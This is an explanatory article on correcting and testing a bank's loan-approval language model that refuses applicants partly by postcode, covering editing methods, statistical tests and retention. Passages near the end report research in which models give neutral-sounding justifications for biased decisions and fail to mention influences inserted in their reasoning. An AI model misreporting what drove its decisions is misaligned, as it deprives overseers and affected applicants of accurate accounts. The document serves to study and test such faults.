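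Results were worse after repeated edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, every method except a form of fine-tuning was almost unusable, with an average success rate of 9.3%. Across all the methods, the edits also cut the models' performance on unrelated questions to about a fifth of its original level.

One of the six methods, GRACE, keeps its edits in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged. It preserved all the unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its edits worked. The module often failed to recognise a question when a task instruction came before it. The bank's stored notes, by contrast, reach the model as text. Yang, Sun and colleagues did not test that approach and accept that it may work better for answering questions.

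Barez and colleagues credit two newer methods that were not among the six, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, with greatly reducing side effects and making edits more effective. But Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, still found serious problems when they separately scored whether a model learned an edit, whether it kept the edit, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Six selected setups that stored edits with LoRA all learned the new facts, but none met the standard for keeping them or for leaving other answers alone. ROME kept its edits but disturbed unrelated answers at all 13 settings tested. No editor was best across all the models and tests.

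### What would suit the loan model

Fact editing isn't suited to correcting the refusal, because the fault is a tendency that affects many applications and there is no single false statement to replace. It would be suitable if the model had wrongly learned that the applicant's employer had gone bankrupt. Even then, the bank could instead put the correct fact in the prompt and delete it when it went out of date.

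| Correction | Access needed | Cost | How to undo it | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or stored note | The text sent to the model | Writing it, plus extra tokens on each use | Delete the text | The model may ignore it or apply it too widely |
| Steering | Activations of the running model | Paired texts, and tests of layers and strengths | Stop altering the activations | Less relevant answers, more so at high strength |
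| Concept bottleneck | A model built or trained for the purpose | Labelled concepts and training | Return to the old model | Loses information that the list leaves out |
| Edited fact | The weights | One calculation per fact | Restore a copy of the old weights | Changes to unrelated facts, which build up over many edits |

The manager should first try an instruction, since that takes little effort, or remove the postcode from the application. Steering is worth the effort if the bank runs its own model and details it can't delete from the file still reveal where the applicant lives.

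## Checking that a correction works and does no harm

Suppose the credit manager first tries adding the instruction "Do not use the postcode" to the system prompt. The model now approves the applicant who complained. But it had approved the same application in 12 of 100 runs before the change, so one approval may be luck. The manager also doesn't know yet whether the instruction helps or harms other applicants.

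### The tests, in order

1. Run the failing case again. The model used to refuse the original application 88 times in 100 and the copy with another postcode 31 times. With the rule, the two counts should be close. If both are near 88, the postcode has stopped mattering but the applicant is no better off.
2. Reword the application, for example by writing "one year and two months" for "14 months" or changing the order of the fields.
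3. Test related cases, meaning other applications in pairs that differ only in postcode, then pairs that differ in something else that reveals the area. This measures generality.
4. Test unrelated cases, which the rule should leave alone. This measures locality.
5. Repeat the runs of every file and compare majority decisions. Run the old prompt twice as well, to see how many decisions change when the prompt stays the same.
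6. Run the same tests some weeks later, and after any change to the model, the prompt or the stored notes. This measures retention.

Even if a model is frozen, a correction in its prompt may stop working because a later line conflicts with it or the provider switches to a new version. To measure retention, Tablan and colleagues used a hold rate, the share of tasks solved in one round that the agent solved again in the next. If the rule had fixed 41 files and 37 were still right a month later, the hold rate would be 90%. Some loss is likely even if nothing has changed, because a few of the 41 will have come out right by chance, so the manager should also recount the failures in the whole set.

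The person who wrote the rule should not write the tests, because they will tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the rule. Loan officers who haven't seen the rule could choose the files and agree on the right decisions before anyone runs the model.

The bank must also keep the test files out of the complaints, worked examples and notes it uses to make corrections. Otherwise the rule may fit those files and fail on others, as some of GEPA's prompts did. Whenever the manager rewords the rule after seeing a test result, the test files become feedback too, so the bank needs a reserve set for the final check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain a model to do better on some safety benchmarks, then judged the result on a benchmark the agents had not worked on.

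### Fixes and breaks

For the third step, the manager uses the 200 pairs of applications from the earlier test of the model's explanations. The postcode changed the decision in 50 pairs before the rule and in 12 after it.

| | Postcode matters after | Postcode doesn't matter after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode mattered before | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Postcode didn't matter before | 3 | 147 | 150 |
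| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The rule fixed 41 pairs and broke 3. McNemar's test, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947, is designed for before-and-after comparisons like this. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it, the test asks whether a change fixes more cases than it breaks, and ignores the cases that stayed the same. With f fixes and b breaks, the statistic is

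(f − b)² ÷ (f + b) = (41 − 3)² ÷ (41 + 3) = 1,444 ÷ 44 = 32.8

If the rule had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test for detecting damage to language models. This version treats each of the 44 changed pairs as a coin toss, equally likely to be a break or a fix if the rule had no effect. The chance of three or fewer breaks in 44 tosses is less than one in a billion.

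The same 200 pairs produced both counts, so treating the counts as if they came from different sets of files would be a mistake. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, in typical comparisons of language models, this mistake makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is, so real damage can be dismissed as noise.

The size of the effect does depend on all 200 pairs. The share in which the postcode matters fell by (41 − 3) ÷ 200, or 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 25. The postcode still matters in 6% of pairs, which may be too high however small the p-value is. The manager should also check what the model now decides in the 41 fixed pairs, because a pair counts as fixed even if the model now refuses both versions for an applicant who could repay.

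Retesting only the 50 pairs that had failed would have taken less work, but the results would have been misleading. The retest would have missed the three breaks, and some of the 50 would have looked fixed by chance alone.

### Street names and unrelated files

The manager then replaces the postcodes in the 200 pairs with street names. The decision still differs in 41 pairs (by coincidence, the same as the number of fixes). Without a street-name run from before the rule, the manager can't tell whether the rule helped with street names, but a fifth of the pairs is far too many. The rule mentions postcodes, but the model can evidently respond to the area without one.

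What models learn to avoid in training can depend just as much on exact wording. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models invoked race when a prompt described someone as "Black", but not when it used the Spanish word, and never when it used "Indigenous".

For the fourth step, the manager runs 500 unrelated files with and without the rule. Fifteen decisions change, nine for the worse and six for the better. McNemar's statistic is (9 − 6)² ÷ 15, or 0.6, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 61% of the time. Some of the 15 decisions may have changed at random, and the second run of the old prompt shows how many such changes to expect.

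The net loss is 3 decisions in 500, or 0.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.1, so this result doesn't show that the rule is harmless. Zhao and colleagues handle such results by setting a limit in advance. A correction passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and is inconclusive if it crosses the limit. In one of their tests, with a limit of 5 points, an edit made with ROME did 4.64 points of damage to unrelated answers, but the interval reached 6.42, so the result was inconclusive.

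With a limit of 1 point, the result for the loan rule is also inconclusive, and at these rates the bank would need about 7,200 files to show that the loss is below the limit. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out examples that are unlikely to flip, because they add work but no information. The bank could therefore test mostly borderline applications, though the rate of harm among them will be higher than among all applicants.

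Some of the unrelated files should also pair useful information with the thing the model has to ignore. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* considers a Black person's report that makes it 80% likely that a chip is red. A model should use the report and disregard the person's race, but models often discarded both. The problem got worse when models were given the kind of warning a practitioner would try first. Similarly, a loan model told to ignore the postcode might also ignore the line saying that the applicant has owned the house at that address for ten years.

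### Keep, narrow or withdraw

The manager should keep the rule for now but rewrite it. Withdrawing it would restore the postcode's effect in 41 pairs and remove it in only 3, and the rule does no clear net harm in the unrelated files.

The manager should then read the nine decisions that got worse. If the model has stopped checking the address in several of them, the manager should narrow the rule to the lending decision, as in the longer wording suggested earlier. If the nine have nothing in common, and about as many decisions differ between two runs of the old prompt, the changes are probably noise. But if they include loans to people who plainly can't repay, the manager should withdraw the rule whatever the statistic is.

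Narrowing does nothing about the street names. A broader ban on using location might help, but removing the whole address from what the model reads is more likely to work. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of correction. Five models scored 60 Japanese CVs, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Instructing the models to completely disregard the name and gender did not meaningfully reduce the difference, and for Llama 3.3 70B it grew slightly. When software replaced the names with a placeholder, the difference almost disappeared.

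However, the replacement clashed with GPT-4o's content safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests. Removing information therefore needs testing like any other correction. It can also leave clues to what was removed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, and models treated candidates differently depending on whether the college was historically Black.

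### Asking the model whether it obeys

Asking the model "Did you use the postcode?" is much quicker but unreliable. The prompt now contains a rule against using the postcode, so the model will probably answer "no" whether or not it followed the rule. A "yes" may also be wrong, since *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that requiring models to report planted hints made them report some that weren't there.

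Models also tend not to report influences that are visible in their own reasoning. In an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into a model's chain of thought, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts changed the answers, but the models did not mention that influence when asked.

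Counting mentions in the loan model's explanations is no better. Before the rule, the model mentioned the postcode in 25 of the 200 pairs. If that fell to zero, someone who read only the explanations would think the rule had worked perfectly, although the postcode still decided 12 pairs. (Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, couldn't reveal the problem, because it is undefined when there are no mentions.)

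The hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* show that a factor can still bias a model's decisions when the prompt forbids bias and the model's explanation doesn't mention the factor. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In realistic settings, the models still favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, while their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications. Because every prompt had such an instruction, the experiments can't show that the instructions caused the models to leave race and gender out of their reasoning.

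Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Recording what changed before each decision

By the time the manager repeats the tests, the bank may have made several other corrections. Suppose it adds the postcode rule on Monday and a note about late payments on Wednesday. A decision the model makes on Tuesday is evidence about the first change only, but readers can't tell this from a report that lists only "two corrections this week".

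Zhao and colleagues designed their Control Map, published in October 2026, to prevent this kind of confusion. For each scored answer, it records which updates were already complete, and in what order. It then gives separate verdicts on learning, retention and locality, and a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

One experiment shows why the number of updates is a poor summary. Researchers divided a small model's layers into four groups, updated each group at a different frequency, and tried all 24 ways of assigning the frequencies. Although the number of updates was the same each time, the model's accuracy at finding one item in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

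In another experiment, damage to unrelated answers seemed to depend on how many updates came before the test question. The researchers then compared pairs of runs with the same updates in the same order. In all 1,600 pairs, both runs ended with the same model and the same damage, so the pattern was no longer evidence that the number of earlier updates mattered.

The Control Map is only as good as the evaluator's list of ways in which an update could affect an answer. Also, the experiments changed the internal state of small models, whereas the bank is changing text. Still, the bank can easily copy the bookkeeping by logging the model version, the exact prompt and the notes that the software retrieved for every decision.

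### Comparing an update with a stored note

A bank that runs its own model might train a correction into the weights, and would then have to decide what counts as success. Perplexity is a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common shortcut of treating a fall in perplexity after an update as proof that the model has learned something.

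Researchers gave three Qwen3 models invented facts, such as access codes, and made one small LoRA update for each. The models then assigned a higher probability to the right answers. But when the researchers removed the original text and asked for the codes, no model produced any of them, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. A correction to the loan model could fail in the same way if it cut the probability of refusal from 90% to 60%, because refusal would still be the more likely decision.

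A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9% for direct questions and 54.2% for reworded ones. But it also cut the score for leaving unrelated answers alone from 97.9% to 9.7%, a harm that testing only recall would have missed.

Song and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare such updates with explicit memory, such as stored notes, using the same information, questions and scoring. In 72 cases where a later correction replaced an old code, the model never gave either code after the small update. With a memory that overwrote the old entry, it gave only the corrected code in 68 cases and both codes in the other four. But explicit memory can also fail. When the researchers added misleading passages, a simple keyword search never ranked the right passage first in 48 attempts.

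The tests used small models and a deliberately minimal update, so better training methods may do well. Still, it is sensible for the bank to require the comparison. If a stored note corrects as many applications as retraining and disturbs fewer others, the bank has little reason to retrain, unless the notes take up too much of the context window or the search often misses them.

### When to stop patching

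Each rule the bank adds takes more work to test than the last, because the manager has to rerun the tests for all the earlier ones. Patching is reasonable while each correction has a clear scope and passes its tests, but not when the same fault keeps returning in new forms. If the bank bans postcodes, then street names, and then finds that the employer's address has the same effect, banning that too is unlikely to end the problem. Other reasons to stop are growing damage to unrelated files and a rule that needs rewriting after every model update. The manager should set these limits in advance, because it is tempting to try one more wording.

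If the remaining errors are serious, the bank should first have loan officers make these decisions instead of the model, which it can do without knowing the cause. If the bank rents its model, it would next run the same tests on a different one. A bank with an open-weight model can consider retraining it if the fault affects many applications and the bank has enough examples with reliable decisions.

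Retraining may not fix the fault either. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a developer with full access to its model has this problem, a bank should not expect a few hundred corrected loan files to remove every effect of location.

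Chen and colleagues had more success. Their agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on the benchmark kept in reserve, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Existing benchmarks could measure these failures, which may be why they were easier to fix than something as broad as character. The postcode's effect is also easy to measure, so retraining has a fair chance of reducing it. The street-name pairs would be a good test of the retrained model, provided the bank has kept them out of the training data.
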